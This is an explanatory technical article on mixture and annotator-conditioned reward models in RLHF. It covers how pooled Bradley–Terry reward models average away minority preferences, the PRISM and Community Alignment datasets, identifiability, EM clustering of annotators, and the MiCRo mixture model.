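# Mixture and annotator-conditioned reward models as representations of plural values

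## What one reward model does with people who disagree

Mixture reward models and annotator-conditioned reward models are two ways of training an AI system on the judgments of people who want different things from it. Both are variations on the ordinary reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is higher for responses people prefer. Chatbot developers use these numbers as a training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually train one reward model for everybody. The argument for using a different approach depends on what that one model does when people disagree, most of which can be derived with a few lines of algebra.

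### From comparisons to a trained model

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person, called an annotator, preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Somebody asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Developers like comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

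To turn labels into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90. Conversely, a probability p corresponds to a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward leaves it unchanged, and no number of labels can determine a reward's absolute level.

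Training minimises the following loss, summed over all the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ).

The network itself is typically a pretrained language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

Next comes the policy, which is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. Developers adjust it to maximise

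average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another), and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, the policy can drift into odd responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The best policy under this objective has a closed form: π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). A light penalty therefore magnifies small reward gaps. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow large in the policy for this reason.

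### The average that nobody holds

The Bradley–Terry formula has no slot for the annotator. As Liu and colleagues point out, using it on everybody's labels amounts to assuming that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Suppose instead that the population consists of groups, that group u makes up a share η(u) of it, and that a member of group u prefers A to B with probability Pᵤ. A label from a randomly drawn annotator then favours A with probability

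P(A ≻ B | x) = Σᵤ η(u) · Pᵤ(A ≻ B | x).

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a pooled reward model, one trained on everyone's labels together, is fitted to exactly this weighted average. For a single pair, let p be the average above and q the model's predicted probability. The expected loss per label is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p. The groups affect this loss only through p.

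If 80% of annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.9 and the other 20% prefer it with probability 0.1, the pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the pooled reward gap is ln(0.74 / 0.26), about 1.05. The groups' own gaps are +2.2 and −2.2, so the pooled reward model encodes a mild preference for A that no annotator holds. If the starting model gives A and B equal chances and β is 1, the trained policy produces A 74% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds in favour of A are about 35,000 to 1.

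The 0.74 also can't tell us that there are two groups, because a population of identical people who each preferred A with probability 0.74 would generate the same labels. The 1.05 is not the average of the groups' gaps, which is 0.8 × 2.2 − 0.2 × 2.2, or about 1.32. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that without information about the annotators, no algorithm can reliably recover even the ranking of responses by average reward.

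In one of their examples, nine people in ten slightly favour a response (reward 1 against 0.5 for the alternative), and the tenth finds it offensive (reward −10 against 0.5). The pooled probability of preferring the offensive response is 0.56, although its average reward is lower, at −0.1 against 0.5. The tenth person's label counts as one vote, however strong the objection. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot with the same problem. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

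With more than two responses, a pooled reward model may not be able to match all of the groups' average preference probabilities. Shirali and colleagues take two equal groups whose rewards for three responses are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). Averaging the groups' probabilities gives a reward gap of 1.00 between the first and second responses and 1.42 between the second and third. In a single reward function, the gap between the first and third would be the sum, 2.42, but the averaged probability for that pair corresponds to 2.40. This small mismatch proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model.

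Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that in RLHF, a reward model fitted to pooled preferences ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that favors broadly acceptable options, if the model can give each response any score. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium. Medium ranks first in the pooled ranking even though it has the lowest average reward. The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developers sampled for comparison, even with unlimited data.

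All this assumes that every label reaches the training set. Developers often ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority verdict, which further reduces the minority's influence before training begins. With three randomly chosen annotators per pair in the 80/20 example, the majority favours A with probability 0.83, and the fitted gap rises from 1.05 to 1.60.

Disagreement of this kind is common among real annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets and found diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. It attributed most of the disagreements to factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts, and fewer to annotator error. Standard reward models scored the divided pairs about as decisively as pairs annotators agreed on, even when trained on every label.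 This is worse than the averaging result predicts, since averaging should pull the divided pairs towards 0.5. A likely reason is that the result assumes many labels per pair, whereas a real reward model is trained on only a handful and has to generalise from other prompts.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that when groups differ, the loss of a single Bradley–Terry model has a lower bound, however flexible the reward function. This bound rises with the variance of the groups' reward gaps. In the 80/20 example, the lowest possible loss is about 0.57 per label, while a predictor that knew the annotator's group could reach 0.33. The improvement comes entirely from knowing the group. If the annotator is unidentified, two perfect group models combined in the right proportions predict the same 0.74 probability as the single model.

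### How far the minority falls

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect by training single reward models on two opposed groups of users mixed in different ratios. They simulated the annotators with GPT-4. For one group, they told it to choose responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and for the other, responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The table gives each model's accuracy in predicting held-out labels.

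| Majority : minority | Majority group | Minority group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the drop in accuracy on the minority's choices happens by 2:1, where the model is already slightly below chance. Accuracy then falls gradually to 0.42. On the majority's choices, accuracy rises about six points at the first step and doesn't improve after that.

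The overall column is the plain mean of the two group columns, so it weights the groups equally at every ratio. In the last row, a test set drawn like the training data would weight them 10:1, giving an overall accuracy of 0.689, practically the same as in the first row. A developer who looked only at that number would notice nothing wrong.

Because the annotators are simulated, this result shows the mechanism clearly but is a poor guide to how large the effect is in practice. GPT-4 under a fixed instruction judges by one attribute, whereas real people differ on many attributes at once and also agree on a lot.

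### The impossibility theorem

The same paper carries the argument through to the policy. Let Fᵤ(π) be the training objective from earlier, average reward minus the penalty, scored with group u's own reward function. Let πᵤ be the policy that maximises it. The alignment gap of a policy π for group u is

gapᵤ(π) = Fᵤ(πᵤ) − Fᵤ(π),

which is what the group loses by getting π instead of a policy trained for that group alone. Chakraborty and colleagues state that for the policy trained on the pooled reward model,

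gapᵤ ≥ [ λ / (64 β² L) ] · [ ε (1 − η(u)) / D² ].

Under this bound, a group with distinctive preferences and a small share of the labels must end up some minimum distance short of its own best policy. The number ε measures distinctiveness as the distance between group u's label probabilities and those of a reference group, minus the largest such distance for any other group. The remaining symbols are constants from the proof, which assumes the reward is linear in some features of the prompt and response. D bounds the size of those features, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and L is a smoothness constant for the logarithm of the policy.

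In the 80/20 example, ε is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For the minority, ε(1 − η(u)) is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is the distance between the pooled probability, 0.74, and the minority's own, 0.1. For the majority, it is 0.16.

The last step of the published proof contains a slip. The gap is at least a constant times the squared distance between two sets of reward parameters, and that distance is at least ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D. The whole fraction should therefore be squared, but the published formula squares only the 4D. The correction changes 0.64 to 0.41 and weakens the guarantee, but doesn't change its direction.

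A larger reservation is that the theorem compares the pooled policy with each group's own best policy. Shirali and colleagues likewise describe the result as a bound on the distance to a subpopulation's optimum. When the groups' optima differ, any single policy falls short of at least one of them, whatever method produced it.

That includes the max-min policy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose as a remedy, which makes the lowest group reward as high as possible. In the running example, with β at 1 and an even starting model, the majority's best policy produces A 90% of the time and the minority's produces it 10% of the time. The pooled policy produces A 74% of the time and leaves gaps of 0.10 for the majority and 1.16 for the minority. If each group's rewards are centred on zero, the max-min policy produces A half the time and leaves a gap of 0.51 for both. Whether this equal split is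 fairer depends on who ought to bear the loss, which can't be determined from the theorem.

Training more than one reward function at least leaves open how to settle disagreement until after the fitting. Group reward models score responses as separate groups of annotators would, and a mixture reward model adds weights for the groups' shares. An annotator-conditioned reward model is a single model that takes a representation of the annotator as an extra input. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers this representation from a few of that person's labels. The reward models in an anonymous ensemble all have the same target and differ only in random seed or data sampling, so none of them represents a particular person or group.

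## Deciding what each reward model stands for and collecting the labels

A developer who wants several reward models must first decide what each one represents. It could be a declared group (people who share a recorded trait such as country, age or party), a cluster (annotators whose labels an algorithm has found to be alike), an individual, or a named value such as brevity or honesty, regardless of who holds it. A plural set is a collection of reward functions that differ in order to represent differences between people or values.

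A reward model for a group, cluster or individual is defined by whose labels trained it, while one for a named value is defined by what it rewards. Knowing whose labels trained a model doesn't tell a developer what it rewards. A reward model trained on Brazilian annotators' labels may have learned something about Brazilian values, or only that these annotators liked long answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) found in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that people gave higher scores to longer responses and to ones that ended with a question, and lower scores to refusals, although surface features like these explained only 6% of the variance.

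Labels can also represent a value without recording any annotator's preferences. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o pick which of two responses better fitted a value such as traditionalism, and used its picks as training labels. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o's picks matched the hand labels 86% of the time for one pair of opposed values and 78% for another.

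Naming what an already trained reward model represents is harder. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, compared a learned reward function with eleven named concepts. They found that the match depended on which language model had written each concept's example texts, and this effect was larger than the matches themselves.

### Why two people's labels differ

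Two groups can hold the same values and still give different labels because they know different things. In the earlier example about the South African president, someone who last followed the country's politics in 2017 might well prefer the answer naming Jacob Zuma, and would prefer it again if asked next week. A reward model built for such people would reward a factual error.

Annotators also differ in how strict they are. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), experts scored several possible answers to each question in a mental healthcare dataset. Some were "inclusive" and others held answers to a higher standard. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a personal offset and slope for each expert, so that a strict expert and a lenient one could agree about which answer was better.

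Annotators may also disagree through carelessness. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a 50/50 split among anonymous annotators is consistent with three different situations. Everyone may be choosing at random, so separate reward models would only fit noise. Half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, which would justify separate reward models. Or nobody may have a preference, but the form required them to pick one.

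Asking the same person twice helps. Saravanan and colleagues show that

(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement of one person with themselves) = τ / 2,

where τ is the variance, across annotators, of each person's average answer when the labels are coded +1 and −1. In the 80/20 example, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 38% of the time (2 × 0.74 × 0.26), but one annotator asked twice gives two different answers only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If everyone were identical and preferred A with probability 0.74, both figures would be 38%. Repeated labels therefore expose the lasting disagreement that the pooled 0.74 hides. The calculation does assume that the second answer is a fresh one. Somebody who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are.

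Repeating a comparison doesn't identify annotators who were undecided but had to choose. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that a forced comparison records an undecided person's answer the same way as a clear preference, though the two may deserve different moral weight. Letting annotators abstain gives a direct measure of how many are undecided.

Doing this question by question takes many labels. In the simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, each question had 512 anonymous labels, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with the option to abstain. Neither the repeated pairs nor the option to abstain separates taste from knowledge, because a misinformed annotator can be as consistent as a well-informed one.

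### For and against fixed groups

Declared groups are convenient because many people's labels go into each reward model, a developer can look up a new user's country before that user has labelled anything, and an outsider can easily check whether a particular minority has a reward model. Shirali and colleagues sort people into types because learning a separate reward function for every individual is impractical with finite data. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, concede that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, but note that psychometrics and economics routinely approximate such spectra with a few discrete types.

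Who benefits also depends somewhat on which groups the raters belong to. Kirk and colleagues used their data to simulate letting 100 people choose one language model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, the US population as a whole seemed to do slightly better than with a representative sample of 100, but non-white participants did worse.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue against using fixed groups, an approach that assumes each group has one coherent set of preferences across contexts. In their view, people's preferences are fluid and depend heavily on context, traits explain only part of the variation, and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Dividing people more finely would make each group more uniform but soon leave too little data per group. For example, dividing PRISM's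 1,500 participants by ten regions, five age bands and two genders would leave an average of 15 people per group.

The PRISM evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much traits explain preferences, because it concerns the topics people raise with a chatbot rather than the responses they like. Kirk and colleagues tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and birthplace predicted those topics. They found a real but patchy relationship, with 11% of the coefficients significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%.

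Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 language models by participants' ratings. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. However, random samples of 100 people also produced quite different winners, so some of these differences may be noise. Americans also disagreed among themselves, with the most popular model being their top pick in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared.

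Grouping people by traits also leaves a lot of disagreement within each group. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that differed on two scales, secular versus traditional and self-expression versus economic and physical security. In every country, substantial numbers of people fell into each of the four quadrants these scales create.

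Most people scored near the middle, with no sign of separate groups, which makes it harder to justify basing reward models on clusters as well as on countries. But the scores are noisy. Each participant saw 20 prompts, about 14 of which concerned these two scales, so each score averages roughly seven choices. Someone who chose at random would typically score about 0.15 from the midpoint on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the apparent variation within countries must be noise.

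The claim about context has weaker support. Among the same participants in PRISM, Zephyr 7B ranked highly in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. This could mean that people want different things in an argument than when asking for a recipe, or equally that the two models are good at different things.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants for a follow-up study, *PRISM-X*, and found that they viewed systems that ask for their preferences more favourably than systems that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. This finding favours individual reward models. However, Halpern and colleagues worry that giving each user a private set of values will create echo chambers, so they aim for a small number of reward functions.

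### What PRISM and Community Alignment contain

The records a developer needs depend on what each reward model stands for. To train a group reward model, the developer needs to know the relevant trait of the person who gave each label. To find clusters, the developer only needs to know which labels came from the same person. Training individual reward models requires this too, along with many labels per person. A reward model for a named value requires no information about annotators, only a reliable way to tell which response fits that value better. Measuring disagreement directly requires several people to judge the same responses, because otherwise different labels may just reflect different questions.

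PRISM and Community Alignment are the two main public datasets that link labels to annotators. The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues, who compare these two datasets with HH, an older dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In the table, a comparison is one conversation turn in which an annotator judged two or more responses.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
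| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Labels linked to annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023 from online workers born in 75 countries. Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI system should behave. They then held up to six conversations with language models, split among topics of their choice, topics important to them and topics that people around them disagree about. In the first turn, they saw responses from up to four of 21 models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two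 responses at each turn.

This produced 68,371 ratings, each linked to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile. A developer can turn them into preference pairs by comparing the scores within a turn, so four ratings give up to six pairs. The UK and US samples roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the dataset as a whole skews white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

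PRISM's weakness for studying disagreement is that participants wrote their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts, including one from seven religious and seven irreligious people who all asked whether God exists. Their preferences still differed, but each person was rating freshly generated responses.

Community Alignment is better in this respect, because its annotators answered some prompts from a fixed list as well as writing their own. They worked in the same five countries the survey covered and chose the best of four responses at each turn. For 44% of comparisons they also explained their choice in writing, which gives a developer some chance of telling whether it reflected taste or knowledge. The dataset has 3,603 annotators; the figure of 15,000 sometimes quoted for it is the number of people surveyed.

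The choice of responses matters as much as the choice of people to judge them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the language model writes only secular replies, collecting more labels won't reveal the difference. They found that four responses sampled from one model in the usual way included a traditional one 15% of the time, on average across 21 models. Asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Community Alignment uses this method for most of its responses. PRISM drew on 21 models but didn't use the method, and models trained on its responses with value-based labels barely moved towards the intended values.

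### Why annotator identifiers matter

Suppose half of a population ranks three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, C, A and the other half rank them A, C, B.

| | A, B, C and C, B, A | B, C, A and A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
| First choice is B | 0% | 50% |
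| Prefer B to C, among those who prefer A to B | 100% | 0% |

A developer cannot tell the two populations apart from anonymous preference pairs, however many they collect, even though B is the first choice of half the people in one population and of nobody in the other. The last row of the table shows that only two labels known to come from the same person would be needed to distinguish the populations.

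A quantity is identifiable if enough data could determine it uniquely. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the distribution of preferences in a population is not identifiable from anonymous pairs, even when every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model. They assume each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, with weights β. If half the population has weights β and half has −β, the two groups' probabilities of preferring one response in a pair to the other add up to 1, so their average is always 0.5. This holds for every β, including zero, where everyone is indifferent between the responses.

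Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and look for any set of reward functions whose votes match the annotators' on each pair, a property they call pairwise calibration. In the example above, one reward function that ranks A, B, C and another that ranks C, B, A would together match the second population's votes perfectly, although nobody in it holds either ranking.

Anonymous pairwise comparisons are sometimes enough to identify a mixture. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is identifiable, even when both groups' rewards and shares are unknown, if there are at least five items and the exact preference probability is known for every pair.

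Five is the smallest number of items that gives at least as many equations as unknowns. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each giving one equation. The unknowns are n − 1 reward gaps for each of the two groups and one share, or 2n − 1 in total. Four items give six equations for seven unknowns, and five items give ten equations for nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the equations as polynomials and showed that the number of solutions is the same for almost all parameter values. They then solved one numerical case with computer algebra and found only the true answer and the same answer with the two groups' names swapped.

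"Almost all" leaves out a set of parameters with zero volume, which includes the case of two equal groups with exactly opposite preferences. Developers often want separate reward models because they suspect something close to this case. For parameters near the excluded set, telling the candidate solutions apart is likely to take an enormous number of labels.

The theorem also does not cover three or more groups, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) still describes these mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze". It does not apply to each prompt separately in PRISM's opening turns or Community Alignment, because annotators saw at most four responses at a time. A reward model can use similarities between prompts, but identifiability then depends on those similarities being real.

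Asking people to choose among three responses instead of two avoids much of the difficulty. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person is enough, even without identifiers. Suppose half of the annotators give three responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent, but when people choose among all three, the middle response gets only 12% of the votes instead of the third it would get under indifference.

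The theorem applies only when rewards are linear in known features, the features vary in every direction, extreme preferences are rare enough, and what each person sees is unrelated to what that person prefers. PRISM violates the last condition because participants wrote their own prompts and later responses came from the model they had rated highest. Community Alignment's fixed prompts come closer to satisfying it. Its choices among four responses also contain the extra information, as long as the developer doesn't split them into anonymous pairs.

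Three-way choices make the distribution identifiable in principle, but they helped only modestly in a simulation with two opposed personalities where each user gave one label. Models fitted to two-way labels predicted the two groups' choices with accuracies of 0.52 and 0.55, and models fitted to three-way labels reached 0.58 for both. Models trained on plentiful data with each user's true group known reached 0.76 and 0.77.

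The other remedy is to record which labels came from the same annotator. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels per person are enough to estimate how much reward gaps vary across the population, which can't be done reliably from anonymous data. Their method relies on the same covariance as the repeated-label test, but annotators don't have to answer any question twice. Instead, a model learns how likely one person is to give a particular pair of answers to two different questions, then extrapolates to the case where the questions are the same, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on that extrapolation.

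They also consider the opposite extreme, where someone from every group labels every pair. Even then, if there are more than three groups, a method that trains the policy directly from labels, without a reward model, can guarantee finding the policy with the highest average reward only if it discards every pair on which the groups disagree. If four groups were each evenly and independently divided, that would be seven pairs in eight. Training a reward model for each group and averaging the rewards avoids discarding these pairs but requires more training and storage.

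A person's reward function can be identified from their labels alone if they label enough varied pairs. In the linear case, Chidambaram and colleagues need at least as many pairs as there are features, and the person's exact choice probability on each pair. A single label is a very rough estimate of that probability. Eldagla and colleagues used response features with 4,096 dimensions, while the 200 Community Alignment annotators in their sample, all of whom had at least 50 usable pairs, had a median of 225. A typical annotator therefore supplies far too few labels for a reward model of their own, so an individual reward model has to be learned mostly from other people's labels.

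## Learning one reward model per group when membership is unknown

A developer who has to pool people's labels, but doesn't want to group people by traits such as country or age, can infer the groups from the labels. This sounds circular, because the developer needs the groups to train a reward model for each, and needs the reward models to sort people by which one predicts their labels best, but starts with neither.

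Expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for data with missing information, gets around this by alternating between the two halves of the problem. The version that Chakraborty and colleagues use goes as follows:

1. Fix the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, take the probabilities that a reward model gives to that person's actual labels and multiply them together. Do this for every reward model, and assign the annotator to the one with the largest product.
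3. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' labels, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

Step 2 judges all of a person's labels together, so the procedure only works on data that link labels to annotators.

### One step, worked two ways

Suppose an annotator has given three labels. Reward model 1 gives these labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and reward model 2 gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The likelihood of the three labels is the product of their probabilities, which is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224 under model 1 and 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.108 under model 2. The annotator is therefore assigned to model 1, although model 2 predicts the third label much better. In the next round, only model 1 trains on these three labels.

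This all-or-nothing rule is hard assignment. Chidambaram and colleagues use soft assignment, which divides each annotator between the groups. Write Lᵢ(k) for the likelihood of annotator i's labels under model k, and η(k) for the current estimate of group k's share of the population. The annotator's weight in group k is then

γᵢ(k) = η(k) · Lᵢ(k) / Σⱼ η(j) · Lᵢ(j).

With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the two terms are 0.8 × 0.224 = 0.179 and 0.2 × 0.108 = 0.022, so the annotator's weight in group 1 is 0.89. All three labels now count 0.89 times in model 1's loss and 0.11 times in model 2's. Each group's new share is the average of its weights over all annotators. (Chidambaram and colleagues train language models directly on the labels, without separate reward models, but the assignment step works the same way.)

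The shares matter when labels are few. With equal shares, the same annotator's weight in group 1 would be 0.67, and with shares of 0.2 and 0.8 it would be 0.34. Hard assignment, as Chakraborty and colleagues define it, ignores the shares and picks model 1 in every case. It takes less compute because each label trains one model per round instead of all of them, but it treats an annotator whose group is uncertain the same as one whose group is clear.

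With enough labels, the two methods agree. Thirty labels in the same pattern as these three would favour model 1 by about 1,500 to 1. More similar models require more labels. For example, if one model gives each of an annotator's likely choices a probability of 0.55 and the other gives it 0.45, 19 labels (the median in PRISM) would typically raise the weight of the correct group from 0.5 to only 0.59, and 67 labels (the median in Community Alignment) would raise it to 0.79.

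### Planted groups and real annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues tested EM on 60 simulated users, half from the elementary-school group and half from the PhD group described earlier. After the fourth iteration, every user was in the correct cluster. Results were similar for two other pairs of groups, one divided over concise versus exhaustive answers and the other over friendly, funny answers versus unfriendly ones.

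This shows that the alternation works when its assumptions hold, as they did here because the groups were planted. The algorithm started with the correct number of groups, the groups were the same size, everyone in a group followed the same instruction, and the instructions were close to opposites. If members of one group choose A with probability 0.9 and members of the other with probability 0.1, two choices of A are enough to give odds of 81 to 1 that an annotator belongs to the first group. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't repeat the clustering test on their uneven splits.

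Experiments with planted groups also can't show that real annotators fall into groups, because EM returns as many groups as the developer asks for, even when preferences vary smoothly across the population.

The result was much weaker with real annotators. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) learned a short vector for each of 21 of the workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts for a public dataset. They split the workers into two clusters by the similarity of their vectors and trained a reward model for each cluster. These models predicted held-out labels with accuracies of 53.2% and 52.7%, against 52.1% for one pooled model. Random guessing would score 50%, so the pooled model had barely learned to predict anyone's labels, and splitting it could reveal little.

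The clusters may be noise. When Shashidhar and colleagues represent each worker with eight numbers, the most extreme similarities they list between workers are 0.80 and −0.88, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two random directions in eight dimensions are at least 0.8 alike or opposed about 1% of the time, so chance alone would produce about two such cases among the 210 pairs that 21 workers make. When they used 16 numbers per worker instead, a completely different set of pairs stood out. This small, preliminary experiment with a weak language model is poor evidence that real groups don't exist, but it shows how easily a clustering method can produce groups that look meaningful on a plot.

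### MiCRo

MiCRo, the system that Shen and colleagues built, also learns several reward functions from ordinary preference pairs, but it leaves the annotator out. It freezes a pretrained reward model with 3 billion parameters and trains several small scoring layers, called heads, on top of it. A second small network, the router, reads the prompt and gives each head a weight wₖ(x). The loss for one label is

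−log Σₖ wₖ(x) · σ( rₖ(x, preferred) − rₖ(x, rejected) ).

EM infers an annotator's group from all of their labels together, and each group has one share across all prompts. This method instead treats each label separately and lets the weights vary by prompt. One person's labels on two prompts can therefore train different heads, and two people who disagree about the same prompt get the same weights.

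In its second stage, MiCRo adapts the router to context, a written description of what the user wants, such as clear and easy-to-follow instructions. It needs about 50 labelled examples for each kind of context. For each example, an algorithm called Hedge multiplies every head's weight by exp(−loss / τ), rescales the weights to sum to 1, and trains the router to reproduce the result. A head's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label, so with τ = 1 this is exactly the soft assignment of a single label. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or lower. If one head's loss is just 0.01 lower than another's, its weight relative to the other's then grows by a factor of at least 22,000, so the assignment is effectively hard.

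They justify having several heads with their lower bound on the loss of a single Bradley–Terry model. For K groups, the smallest of which has share ρ, it states that

loss ≥ 2ρK · V + H,

where V is a variance between the groups and H is the loss that would remain for a predictor that knew which group each label came from. As printed, V is the variance of the groups' reward gaps, and that can't be right. In the 80/20 example, 2ρK is 0.8 and V would be 4.8, so the first term alone would be 3.9, yet a model that always predicts 50/50 has a total loss of only 0.69. The inequality does hold if V is the variance of the groups' preference probabilities. It then gives a floor of 0.45, safely under the true minimum of 0.57.

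Even when corrected, the theorem does not support MiCRo's first stage. The router sees only the prompt at that stage, so the mixture's loss cannot fall below 0.57 either. Only the second stage adds information that could lower the loss.

Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on two datasets. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated responses on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. In RPR (Reasonable Preference Reversal), each pair comes with two criteria that favour opposite responses. The table gives average accuracy across attributes. The fixed mixture has several heads, but its weights are the same for every prompt.

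| | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 0.763 | 0.659 |
| Fixed mixture | 0.760 | 0.784 |
| MiCRo | 0.783 | 0.822 |

The gain is two percentage points on HelpSteer2 and sixteen on RPR, but much of the RPR gain reflects the design of the test. A single model that isn't given the criterion is bound to do badly on data where the criterion reverses the answer, and it scored only 0.33 on scientific rigour, whereas MiCRo's router had access to the criterion. When Shen and colleagues instead trained on preference-700K, a large general collection of preference pairs, a single head scored 0.800 on RPR and MiCRo scored 0.811.

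MiCRo's heads correspond to attributes and kinds of prompt, not to people. Shen and colleagues describe the heads as hidden subpopulations, but they built the HelpSteer2 and RPR training pairs by taking each attribute in turn and marking the response that did better on it as preferred. The disagreement in the data is therefore between attributes, such as clarity and creativity, rather than between annotators. Of the ten heads trained on RPR, one was correct on every clarity pair but only 35% of the humour pairs, while another was correct on 28% of the clarity pairs and 95% of the humour pairs.

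### Mixture-of-experts reward models

MiCRo is one of the mixture-of-experts reward models, in which a router combines several scoring heads called experts. *PrefMoE* (2026) applies the idea to trajectories, which are recorded sequences of an agent's states and actions. It justifies using several experts on the grounds that annotators may use different criteria, but its router, too, receives only the trajectory.

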